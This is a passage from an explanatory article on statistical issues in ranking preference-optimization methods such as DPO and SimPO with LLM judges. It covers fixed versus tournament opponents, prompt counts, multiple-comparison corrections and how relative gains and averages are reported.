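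Differences of that size are enough to reorder models with similar scores. When the researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of the models held the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% kept their rank between any two lists. Exact rank is a demanding measure, since one swap between neighbours changes the rank of two models, but a claim that a method ranks first is a claim about exact rank.

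### Tournaments and the Bradley–Terry model

Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other. They score it with the Bradley–Terry model, this time giving one strength $\beta_i$ to each model instead of a reward to each answer:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j) $$

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed results most probable:

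$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\max_{\beta} \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} W_{ij}\,\log \sigma(\beta_i-\beta_j)$$

$W_{ij}$ is the number of wins for model $i$ over model $j$. Xu and colleagues add up the judge's probabilities instead of whole wins.

In the example with 100 prompts, A wins 125 of its 200 comparisons, B wins 115 and C wins 60. The fitted strengths are about 0.92, 0.78 and 0, which puts A first. But they imply that A beats B only about 54% of the time, and the true figure is 70%. One number per model cannot represent a matchup that depends on several skills. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) says this poor fit is worst when the data contain only wins and losses, and adds separate terms for cycles.

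To test the tournament, Xu and colleagues compared its ranking with Chatbot Arena's human votes using Kendall's tau. This statistic goes through every pair of models and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ in opposite orders and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. With the length correction, the tournament raised tau from 0.821 to 0.863. For 20 models, which form 190 pairs, this reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13. The length correction itself had a much larger effect, raising AlpacaEval's tau from 0.632 to 0.821.

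A full tournament requires many matches, so the researchers also propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). A new model first faces a random opponent from the ranked list. The software then estimates the new model's strength, matches it with the model closest in strength that it has not yet faced, and repeats. A model joining a list of 20 faces five opponents instead of 20, and the final rankings agree with human votes almost as well as those from the full tournament. *DR-Arena* (2026) uses a similar Swiss-style design to rank six AI research agents.

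*TrustJudge* (2025) instead changes how the software combines the judge's outputs. This reduced transitivity violations by 11 to 37 percentage points across groups of five answers.

### A test of 22 opponents

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of a fixed opponent matters. Five open-weight judges compared every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, making 173,250 comparisons per judge and 866,250 in total.

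For each judge, the researchers applied Bradley–Terry to the full set of comparisons to produce an all-pairs ranking. They then used each model in turn as the fixed opponent, ranked the models using only the comparisons against that opponent, and measured how closely each ranking matched the all-pairs ranking.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best opponent was Gemma 3 27B Instruct, with a tau of 0.957, which means 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the pool, with a tau of 0.818, or 21 pairs in the wrong order. o3 was the worst opponent under all five judges, whether the rankings were compared with the all-pairs ranking or Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

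| Judge | All-pairs ranking, best opponent | All-pairs ranking, o3 | Human ranking, best opponent | Human ranking, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

Agreement is highest when the opponent is a mid-ranked model and falls when the opponent is stronger or weaker. The evidence for this drop is firmer for strong opponents than for weak ones. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was a poor opponent when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge (agreement of 0.827) but a good one when GPT-OSS 120B was the judge (0.922).

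The pattern also appeared on AlpacaEval's prompts with 11 models. Two mid-strength opponents, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct and Qwen2 72B Instruct, reached 0.964. "GPT-4 Turbo (Preview)", probably the version that AlpacaEval 2 uses as its fixed opponent, scored 0.782. Only Falcon 40B Instruct, a much weaker model, did worse, at 0.600. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested 18 opponents and found that stronger ones generally gave worse agreement with human votes when the judge was strong.

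The all-pairs ranking measures only that judge's opinion, though more fully than a ranking from a single opponent does. DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking had a tau of 0.495 with the human ranking, and the rankings from several single opponents had a higher one. The "best" opponent in each row is also partly due to luck, because it is the highest of 22 results. The poor result for o3 is less likely to be luck, because it came last every time.

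Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider the opponent about as important as the judge. The all-pairs rankings of their five judges differed by up to 0.181 in agreement with people, while changing the opponent under a single judge moved agreement by 0.162 to 0.295. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gives the judge more weight. With Claude and Gemini models as judges, changing the judge reordered roughly a fifth to a quarter of model pairs on Arena-Hard. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using o3 as the opponent misplaced 9% of pairs.

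### Informative prompts and sample size

A very strong opponent is a poor choice for comparing models because it beats nearly all of them. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all 21 other models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their verdicts against the opponent differ. The judge's verdicts have five levels, so a narrow loss and a clear loss count as different. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45.5% of prompts were informative with o3 as the opponent, 50.9% with Llama 4 Maverick and 61.1% with o3 Mini, the highest share.

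The researchers then calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs to tell two models apart. Their sign test ignores prompts with equal verdicts and asks whether one model did better on significantly more than half of the rest. If the better model comes out ahead on a share $p$ of the informative prompts, the number of informative prompts required is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

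The constants are for a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For $p = 0.55$, $n$ is 617. Dividing $n$ by the informative share gives the total number of prompts.

| Split on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as opponent | Total with o3 as opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% to 40% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
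| 65% to 35% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% to 30% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% to 25% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, too few to detect a 55% to 45% split even with the most informative opponent. A two-sided test, which allows for either model being better, would need about 783 informative prompts, instead of 617 for a one-sided test. A test that also uses the size of each difference needs fewer prompts. When 54% of prompts are informative, it needed 930 in total in the researchers' simulation, compared with 1,143 for the sign test.

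If every verdict were a plain win or loss, a 55% to 45% split on 45% of the prompts would be a win-rate gap of 4.5 percentage points. SimPO's leads over DPO in the Llama-3-Instruct experiment were smaller, at 2.6 points on AlpacaEval's raw win rate and 1.2 on Arena-Hard v0.1, and both benchmarks have far fewer than 1,372 prompts. The comparison is inexact because AlpacaEval records probabilities rather than plain wins and losses.

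More prompts do not fully make up for a bad opponent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and around 600 prompts, rankings based on the average fixed opponent agreed with people as well as the all-pairs ranking did, but agreement remained far lower when o3 was the opponent.

### Small models against a GPT-4 opponent

"Mediocre" here means mid-strength among the models being compared, so the right opponent for leading models can be much too strong for small ones. If two small models win 10% and 12% of the time against such an opponent, with no ties, both lose on at least 78% of the prompts, and their results can differ on at most 22%.

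The Arena-Hard v2.0 results of Qu and colleagues are an extreme case. DPO and SimPO each beat the opponent on only about 2% of the 500 hard prompts, so at most about 20 prompts could separate them. That opponent was the most informative one for Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 22 models, but it was almost useless for comparing DPO with SimPO.

An opponent that is too weak also makes methods hard to tell apart, because they can all win almost every comparison. The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003 as the opponent, and GPT-4 won 95.3% of comparisons against it, according to the leaderboard on PyPI. *Less Data, Better Alignment* later used the same opponent, and DPO and SimPO both won more than 95% of comparisons, so their results could differ on no more than about 9% of the prompts.

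GPT-4 Turbo is a reasonable opponent for some small models but too strong for others. In Xu and colleagues' table, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 has a raw win rate of 14.7% against it and Vicuna-13B has 6.7%. But after preference optimization, the Llama-3-Instruct models in the SimPO paper won about 40% of the time. If the DPO and SimPO models' wins were independent, their results would differ on about 48% of the prompts. The true share is probably lower, since both started from the same model and are likely to win on many of the same prompts. Still, the opponent's strength is a much smaller concern here than in an experiment where every model scores below 10%.

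### When a fixed opponent makes sense

A fixed opponent makes a public leaderboard easier to extend. The Arena-Hard dataset in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* covers 72 models, all compared with GPT-4-0314 on the same 500 prompts. Adding another model takes 500 judgments, while comparing it with all 72 models would take 36,000. Researchers can also rank a new model against older ones without rerunning the older ones, as long as the judge, its instructions and the opponent's answers stay the same.

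Gao and colleagues found that using a fixed opponent instead of comparing all pairs can reduce accuracy only slightly. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, rankings from all pairs had a rank correlation of 0.911 with Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.907 when GPT-4-0314 was the fixed opponent. With the weaker judge GPT-4o mini, the correlation fell further, from 0.682 to 0.540. For the same number of judgments, using more prompts worked better than making more comparisons on each prompt.

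Those correlations come from models that vary widely in quality. When Gao and colleagues looked only at closely matched models, agreement with people dropped sharply. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by about 0.25 for models within roughly 40 Chatbot Arena rating points of each other. At a 40-point gap, the better model should win about 56% of the time. They say these benchmarks are commonly used to compare models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and most comparisons of preference-optimization methods are of that kind.

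For such comparisons, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an outside opponent where possible. With two or three models, they recommend comparing every pair directly. Three models form three pairs, so this takes as many judgments as comparing each model with an outside opponent. When a paper proposes a new method, the new model can serve as the opponent for the older methods, as long as the paper draws no conclusions about how the older methods rank among themselves. Only a full ranking of four or more models calls for a fixed opponent, and the researchers then suggest choosing one of middling strength and reporting its informative share. A trial with as few as ten prompts was enough to identify the least informative opponents.

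Judging SimPO directly against each of the eight older methods on AlpacaEval would also have taken 6,440 judgments, fewer than the 7,245 needed to judge all nine trained models against GPT-4 Turbo. The eight tests would call for a multiple-comparison correction, and later papers could not add their own methods to the resulting table. But each result would show directly whether the judge prefers SimPO's answers to those of the older method.

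## Tables that compare many methods at once

The SimPO paper's main table has ten rows and twenty columns and covers four starting models, with the Llama-3-Instruct results filling one quarter of it. Most papers that propose a preference-optimization method include a similar table, usually with the best number in each column in bold.

Bold type gives a lead of 0.7 points the same emphasis as a lead of 8. SimPO has the best score in 15 of the 20 columns, including two ties. It leads none of the four columns of MT-Bench scores from GPT-4, where it ties with DPO for every starting model. Meng and colleagues write that SimPO has the best overall performance "across all benchmarks and settings", which is a fair summary, though SimPO doesn't have the best score in five of the columns.

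### What each layout can show

A table of scores against a fixed opponent ranks the methods within a column, but it doesn't show how any two of them would compare directly. In a test by Khorasani and colleagues on 800 prompts, their full method won 65.3% of comparisons with a DPO-trained model, and a version without its learned scale for each prompt won 56.6%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those scores imply that the full method would beat the reduced one 59.1% of the time, and in a direct comparison it won 57.7%.

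A head-to-head grid shows the win rate of each row's method over each column's, so ten methods fill 90 cells, two for each of the 45 pairs. A grid can reveal cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. These don't show up when every method is compared only with the same opponent. But a grid only compares the methods in it with each other, so without a row for the starting model, it could look exactly the same if every method had made that model worse.

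Win/tie/loss bars show how often a method wins, ties and loses against another. If ties count as half a win, a method that wins 10% of comparisons, ties 80% and loses 10% has a win rate of 50%, and so does one that wins half and loses half. In the first case the judge sees little difference between the two models, while in the second it prefers each model on half of the prompts. Papers often draw one bar for the new method against each older one, which doesn't show how the older methods compare with each other.

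A judge can also rank three or more answers at once, and researchers report each method's average rank. That average depends on which other methods are in the set. In the earlier example with 100 prompts, A beats B on 70 prompts and has the better average rank, 1.75 to B's 1.85. Adding a near-copy of C that always ranks just below C changes A's average rank to 2.20 and B's to 2.00, so B moves ahead although nothing about A or B has changed. This could easily happen in practice, because preference-optimization tables often contain several close variants of one method.

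### Two head-to-head grids

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their own version of DPO that divides each log-probability ratio by the length of the answer. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on one safety dataset and tested it on another. A reward model scored the answers, and the higher score won. They printed the grid because a few answers with extreme rewards can distort an average score. These are the results for each method's best hyperparameter setting:

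| Row's win rate over column | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 49.04% | 47.51% |
| LN-DPO | 49.47% | – | 46.43% |
| SimPO | 51.12% | 51.09% | – |

SimPO's win rate over DPO is 3.6 points higher than DPO's over SimPO, and the same gap with LN-DPO is 4.7 points. Each pair of mirrored cells, such as SimPO over DPO and DPO over SimPO, adds up to between 97.5% and 98.6%. The paper doesn't explain why the sums fall short of 100%, but ties are the most likely reason, since models trained from the same starting point sometimes write identical answers. If ties count as half a win, SimPO's win rate is 51.8% against DPO and 52.3% against LN-DPO.

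These margins are narrow. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points if every verdict is a win or a loss, so 51.8% would be only one standard error from an even split. The same win rate would need about 3,100 prompts to be two standard errors away. Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that the three methods perform similarly at their best.

Viano and colleagues printed a grid for each of three starting models, comparing their three methods with older ones such as DPO, IPO and SimPO. Their mirrored cells don't add up to 100% either, but in this case because the researchers ran two independent judgments for each pair. Suppose one cell gives A a 58% win rate over B and the mirrored cell gives B 46% over A. The second judgment puts A at 54%, so the best single estimate is the average, 56%. The 4-point gap, which readers can see only by checking both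 cells, gives a rough idea of how much the result changes when the judging is repeated.

The grids also supplement the paper's scores against GPT-4 by making it easy to see that neither RDPO nor ML-RDPO is a clear overall winner. RDPO, the method that Viano and colleagues emphasize, had high win rates against every other method with all three starting models. ML-RDPO, another of their methods, generally did even better with Zephyr and Mistral but slightly worse with Llama.

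### The best of ten equal methods

Suppose a paper tests $k$ equally good methods, and each measured score differs from the common true value by an independent, normally distributed error with standard error $\sigma$. The highest score will, on average, exceed the true value by

$$c_k\,\sigma, \qquad c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value falls below $z$. For ten methods, $c_{10}$ is about 1.54. The lowest score falls short by the same amount on average, so the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is twice as large.

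The table uses $\sigma = 1.4$ points, the standard error of SimPO's raw win rate on Llama-3-Instruct. The last column gives the chance that one method, tested against each of the others at the 5% level, would show at least one false win if the tests were independent. For nine tests this is $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%.

| Equally good methods | Best score above true value | Gap between best and worst | Tests | Chance of a false win |
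|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 3.3 points | 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 4.3 points | 9 | 37% |
| 20 | 2.6 points | 5.2 points | 19 | 62% |

Treating the methods' errors as independent is a simplification, because all the methods answer the same prompts. A set of prompts that happens to be easy raises every score without changing the order. If the errors of any two methods have correlation $\rho$, the two columns of points are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With ten methods and a correlation of 0.5, the best score is about 1.5 points too high and the gap is about 3.0 points.

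The tests are also correlated, because a lucky score for the new method helps it against all nine other methods. If the ten scores have independent errors of equal size, the chance of at least one false win is about 23%, compared with 37% if the tests were independent. But the false wins then tend to occur together, so beating many methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

Khorasani and colleagues' results illustrate shared errors. They chose their best 8B model using 400 prompts, on which it won 68.0% of comparisons with DPO, then tested it on 800 fresh prompts, where it won 65.3%. The win rate probably fell because the DPO model, which was the opponent in every comparison, did better on the second set, rather than because the chosen model had been selected for its high score. Ten of the eleven models compared with DPO scored lower on the fresh prompts, and the chosen model's drop of 2.7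 points was the median.

In their 1B results, a method called γ-PO won 47.3% of comparisons with DPO on the 400 prompts, which placed it fifth among the eight older methods in the table besides DPO. On the 800 prompts it won 54.6% and came first, although the researchers had not retrained it or changed the judge. The 7.3-point change is about 2.5 standard errors, which would be surprising for a method chosen in advance. It is less surprising as the largest change among eleven methods, because the chance of at least one changing this much is about 13% if the changes were independent. Khorasani and colleagues label their confidence intervals as unadjusted for selection or multiple comparisons, and they report both the 68.0% and the 65.3% in the abstract.

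Selection can favour either the new method or the older ones. If researchers settle on one new method before testing, selection doesn't inflate its score, but the top score among eight older methods probably owes something to luck, so beating it is a demanding standard. Selection favours the new method when researchers try several versions and report the best one, or when they publish only if their method comes first.

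SimPO's lead on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 is unlikely to be due to random variation in the scores. It came first with all four starting models, beating the best older method by 3.6 to 4.8 points. If all nine methods were equally good and the four experiments were independent, the chance of SimPO coming first every time would be 1 in 6,561. The experiments share prompts, so the actual chance is higher, but four first places are still much stronger evidence than one. They don't rule out an advantage from tuning.

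The raw win rates for Llama-3-Instruct are less decisive. The nine methods range from 27.4% to 40.5%, far too widely for all of them to be equally good. But the top three, SimPO, DPO and R-DPO, are within 2.7 points of one another. That is close to what chance alone would produce, since three equally good methods with independent errors of 1.4 points would spread over about 2.4 points on average.

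### Correcting for many tests

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equal. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level, which a p-value must fall below to count as significant, by the number of tests. With nine tests, a level of 0.05 becomes 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. This keeps the chance of one or more false findings at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent.

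Correcting for multiple comparisons makes researchers miss more real differences. Suppose a single two-sided test at the 5% level would detect a real difference 80% of the time. After a Bonferroni correction for nine tests, the chance of detecting it falls to 51%. Getting back to 80% would take about 66% more prompts.

Holm's method gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, accepting differences until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/9$, and accepts the first $k$ differences. For independent tests, it keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted differences at or below 5%, but it doesn't limit the chance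 of at least one false finding to 5% when some differences are real.

Take nine invented p-values: 0.001, 0.006, 0.009, 0.015, 0.020, 0.045, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80.

| Rule | Differences accepted |
|---|---|
| No correction | 6 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5 |
| Holm | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 1 |

Benjamini–Hochberg detects a larger share of the real differences when there are more of them. If all nine differences in the earlier example were real, it would detect roughly three-quarters of them, compared with about half for Bonferroni. If only one were real, it would do hardly better than Bonferroni.

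*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) is one of the papers that correct for multiple tests. It compares 19 variants with DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using five training runs per method and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO (p = 0.013), and DPOP scored 3.9 points higher (p = 0.019). Both would have counted as improvements without the correction, but neither difference is significant under Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg. ORPO's lead is about 2.5 times the typical variation between runs, so it may well be real, but five runs are too few to establish it at the Bonferroni threshold.

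A correction also needs accurate p-values. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, compared their method, CU-DPO, with ordinary DPO on three sets of mathematics problems for each of seven starting models. They ran 21 paired t-tests, each based on three seeds, and set a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0024. They report a p-value below 0.0001 for every test. But three pairs leave only two degrees of freedom, and the two-sided p-value is then

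$$p = 1 - \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+2}}$$

The 21 comparisons have t-statistics from 14.6 to 18.6, which give two-sided p-values between 0.0029 and 0.0046. None is significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction, but all are under Benjamini–Hochberg. The claim that they clear the strictest standard is therefore wrong for two-sided tests, though one-sided tests would narrowly pass Bonferroni. This error doesn't make the improvements implausible, because they are consistent across all 21 comparisons. The tests also account only for variation between seeds, not for the limited number of test problems. With 150 problems in each test set, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points.

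### Which results a paper displays

No correction can account for results that a paper leaves out. Even when the table includes every result, the abstract usually mentions only a few. SimPO's abstract reports gains over DPO of "up to 6.4 points" on AlpacaEval 2 and "up to 7.5 points" on Arena-Hard. Each is the largest of four differences, and the two come from different starting models.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: lead over DPO | AlpacaEval 2: lead over best older method | Arena-Hard: lead over DPO | Arena-Hard: lead over best older method |
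|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 6.4 | 4.1 (R-DPO) | 6.2 | 6.2 (DPO) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 5.3 | 4.8 (R-DPO) | 4.7 | −1.6 (CPO) |
| Llama-3-Base | 3.8 | 3.8 (DPO) | 7.5 | 5.6 (IPO) |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 4.4 | 3.6 (R-DPO) | 1.2 | 0.7 (R-DPO) |

*Leads are in percentage points; AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.*

An "up to" figure tends to be too high even when the true gain is the same in every experiment. If each score has an independent error of 1.4 points, each difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.0, and the largest of four differences will exceed the true gain by about 2 points on average. Reporting the smallest difference as well would take only a few more words. Meng and colleagues do something similar in the body of their paper, reporting a lead of 3.6 to 4.8 points over the best older method on AlpacaEval 2.

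The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice to report the largest gain. Mohsin and colleagues report gains of "up to +6.6 points" over the starting model, which had no preference training. In the same table cell, the gain over ordinary DPO is 5.5 points. Reporting the maximum is hardly misleading here, since the smallest of the 21 gains over the starting model is 5.3 points. Their abstract also describes transfer to other mathematics benchmarks as effective, although scores on those benchmarks fell in 6 of 21 cells, by at most 0.7 points.

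A method's rank can depend on which starting models and benchmarks a table includes. On Arena-Hard, CPO came first of the nine methods with Mistral-Instruct but last with Llama-3-Base. With Mistral-Instruct, R-DPO was the best older method on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, but the same trained model came last on Arena-Hard.

The choice of benchmark can also change which methods look strongest. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained several methods from SimPO's four starting models and tested them on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of tasks with checkable answers. With the two Instruct models, DPO and R-DPO did well on following precise instructions and on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, while IPO and CPO did well on difficult mathematics and science questions. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, IPO and CPO trailed DPO with all four starting models. A paper could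 therefore make either pair look stronger by choosing which benchmarks to report.

Viano and colleagues compared their methods with GPT-4 on two benchmarks for each of three starting models. RDPO came first in all three Arena-Hard comparisons. On AlpacaEval, ML-RDPO came first twice and an older method, RPO, came first once. If the paper had reported only the AlpacaEval results, ML-RDPO would have looked like its main contribution.

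In Khorasani and colleagues' 8B results, SimPO beat DPO in 58.9% of comparisons on the 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was lower than DPO's (15.3% compared with 16.4%). The two evaluations differ in prompts, judge, opponent and length correction, so the change in ranking has no single obvious cause. Because the paper reports both results, readers can at least see that SimPO's advantage over DPO depends on the evaluation.

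## Relative gains and averages across benchmarks

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, combined parts of several existing losses into one and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with it. On AlpacaEval 2, the model's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for answer length, rose from 22.92% to 51.66%. The difference is 28.7 percentage points. The relative gain, which divides the difference by the starting value, is 125%, although the paper doesn't quote that figure:

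$$\frac{51.66-22.92}{22.92} = 1.25$$

The phrase "a 28.7% improvement" would be ambiguous here. A reader who took it as a relative gain would expect a final score of 29.5%.

Both numbers also depend on which model RainbowPO is compared with.

| Compared with | Its score | RainbowPO | Difference | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no further training | 22.92% | 51.66% | 28.7 points | 125% |
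| DPO, three passes over the data | 43.65% | 51.66% | 8.0 points | 18% |
| SimPO, three passes | 48.40% | 51.66% | 3.3 points | 6.7% |
| SimPO, one pass | 47.96% | 48.08% | 0.1 points | 0.3% |

The first row mostly measures the benefit of preference optimization in general, since SimPO alone gains 25.5 of the 28.7 points. The other rows are better evidence of whether RainbowPO is a better method.

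A relative gain is also sensitive to errors in the starting score. Meng and colleagues put the same untrained model at 26.0%, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced γ-PO, put it at 28.2%. If the starting score were 28.2%, RainbowPO's gain would shrink from 28.7 to 23.5 points, but its relative gain would drop from 125% to 83%.

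### Averaging SimPO's lead over DPO

Averages add another choice. These are the length-controlled win rates that Meng and colleagues reported for DPO and SimPO with their four starting models:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Difference | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 6.4 points | 42.4% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 5.3 points | 19.8% |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 3.8 points | 20.9% |
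| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 4.4 points | 10.9% |

Let $a_i$ be the older method's score in setting $i$, $b_i$ the new method's score, and $k$ the number of settings. At least four averages could go into an abstract. These are calculated from the published scores, and Meng and colleagues do not claim any of them.

| Summary | Formula | SimPO over DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | $\frac{1}{k}\sum (b_i - a_i)$ | 5.0 points |
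| Mean relative gain | $\frac{1}{k}\sum \frac{b_i}{a_i} - 1$ | 23.5% |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | $\left(\prod \frac{b_i}{a_i}\right)^{1/k} - 1$ | 23.0% |
| Gain in the mean score | $\frac{\sum b_i}{\sum a_i} - 1$ | 19.8% |

Mistral-Base, where DPO scored lowest, accounts for 45% of the sum of the relative gains. Without it, the mean relative gain falls from 23.5% to 17.2%, while the mean difference falls only from 5.0 to 4.5 points. SimPO's lead in points is also largest with Mistral-Base, but the relative gain there is large mostly because DPO's score is low. The same 6.4-point lead over DPO's score with Llama-3-Instruct would be a relative gain of 15.9% instead of 42.4%.

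The gain in the mean score is lower because it weights each relative gain by the older method's score:

$$\frac{\sum b_i}{\sum a_i} - 1 = \sum_i \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}\left(\frac{b_i}{a_i}-1\right)$$

This sum weights Mistral-Base at 15% and Llama-3-Instruct at 40%, whereas the mean relative gain weights each setting at 25%. The unequal weighting makes sense here because all four settings use the same 805 prompts, so the mean score is roughly a win rate over 3,220 comparisons. It makes less sense when the scores come from different scales, such as a win rate and a mark out of 10.

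### Geometric means and log-odds

Computer scientists have had a similar argument about hardware benchmarks. In 1986, Fleming and Wallace argued in *How not to lie with statistics* that taking the arithmetic mean of normalized results leads to mistaken conclusions, and they recommended the geometric mean. A normalized result is a score divided by a reference machine's score, much like the ratio of one method's win rate to another's.

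When relative gains are averaged across benchmarks, the choice of baseline can decide which method looks better. Suppose method A scores 10% on one benchmark and 40% on another, while method B scores 20% on both. B's scores are 2 and 0.5 times A's, so the mean ratio is 1.25 and B looks 25% better. With B as the baseline, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, so A looks 25% better. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 whichever method is the baseline.

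The geometric mean therefore ranks methods the same way whichever one is the reference. It suits quantities such as running times, where halving and doubling should cancel out. Critics in computer performance objected that it isn't proportional to the total time a set of programs takes, which is what a user notices. It has a similar weakness with win rates. In the example, A wins 25% of comparisons on average and B wins 20%, yet their geometric means are equal. It also treats a rise from 1% to 2% the same as a rise from 40% to 80%, and a single score of zero makes it useless.

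The arithmetic mean of ratios is easiest to defend when one method is the agreed reference and proportional changes matter equally in every setting. Even then, its reciprocal can't be used to say how much worse the reference is, because it generally differs from the mean of the inverted ratios.

Win rates have a further complication, because every win rate implies a loss rate. With Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO's wins are 10.9% above DPO's, but its losses are only 7.4% lower. A difference in log-odds avoids this asymmetry. With both win rates written as fractions, the difference is

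$$\Delta = \log\frac{b}{1-b} - \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Swapping wins and losses changes the sign of $\Delta$ but not its size. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two methods are compared against the same opponent, the opponent's strength cancels and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two methods' strengths.

In log-odds, SimPO's lead over DPO is 0.43 for Mistral-Base, 0.26 for Mistral-Instruct, 0.24 for Llama-3-Base and 0.18 for Llama-3-Instruct. The mean lead is 0.28, which multiplies the odds by about 1.32. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the smallest lead would mean that SimPO wins 54.5% of direct comparisons with DPO, and the largest would mean that it wins 60.6%. These conversions are rough, but they are easier to interpret than an average of percentages. Log-odds are a reasonable choice for win rates and pass rates that span a wide range, but they don't suit scores out of 10 and are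 undefined at 0% and 100%.

### Two headlines recomputed

γ-PO adjusts SimPO's target margin separately for each training pair. Sun and colleagues report in their abstract that it "achieves an average 4.4% improvement over other baselines". The figure is the mean of twelve relative gains, from three scores for each of four starting models, and each gain is over the best older method in that column. The mean difference is 1.5 points.

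The main text switches between relative percentages and points. It reports that γ-PO beat SimPO by 6.5% and 7.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral, where the leads were 1.9 and 2.2 points. With Qwen, it reports leads of "6.1" and "5.8", which are points. The table's caption defines its improvement row as a percentage improvement, so a careful reader can work out the units.

Sun and colleagues chose a demanding comparison. If they had compared γ-PO only with SimPO, the method it modifies, the mean relative gain would have been 9.5% and the mean difference 3.5 points.

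Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, report larger gains for LarPO, a method that borrows ranking losses from search engines and trains in several rounds. Their abstract gives "38.9% and 13.7% averaged improvement" on AlpacaEval 2 and MixEval-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult questions. The introduction adds the word "relative", which the abstract omits. The 38.9% is the mean of four relative gains over SimPO:

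| Starting model | Win rate | SimPO | LarPO | Difference | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | length-controlled | 21.5% | 34.9% | 13.4 points | 62.3% |
| Mistral-Base | raw | 20.8% | 37.2% | 16.4 points | 78.8% |
| Mistral-Instruct | length-controlled | 32.1% | 32.9% | 0.8 points | 2.5% |
| Mistral-Instruct | raw | 34.8% | 38.9% | 4.1 points | 11.8% |

No single row is close to 38.9%. LarPO's lead is very large with Mistral-Base but almost zero with Mistral-Instruct on the length-controlled measure. The raw and length-controlled rates come from the same answers, so the average rests on two trained models rather than four independent results. For MixEval-Hard, the same calculation against the best older method for each starting model gives about 15%, while the abstract reports 13.7%.

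Different averages make more difference for LarPO than for γ-PO:

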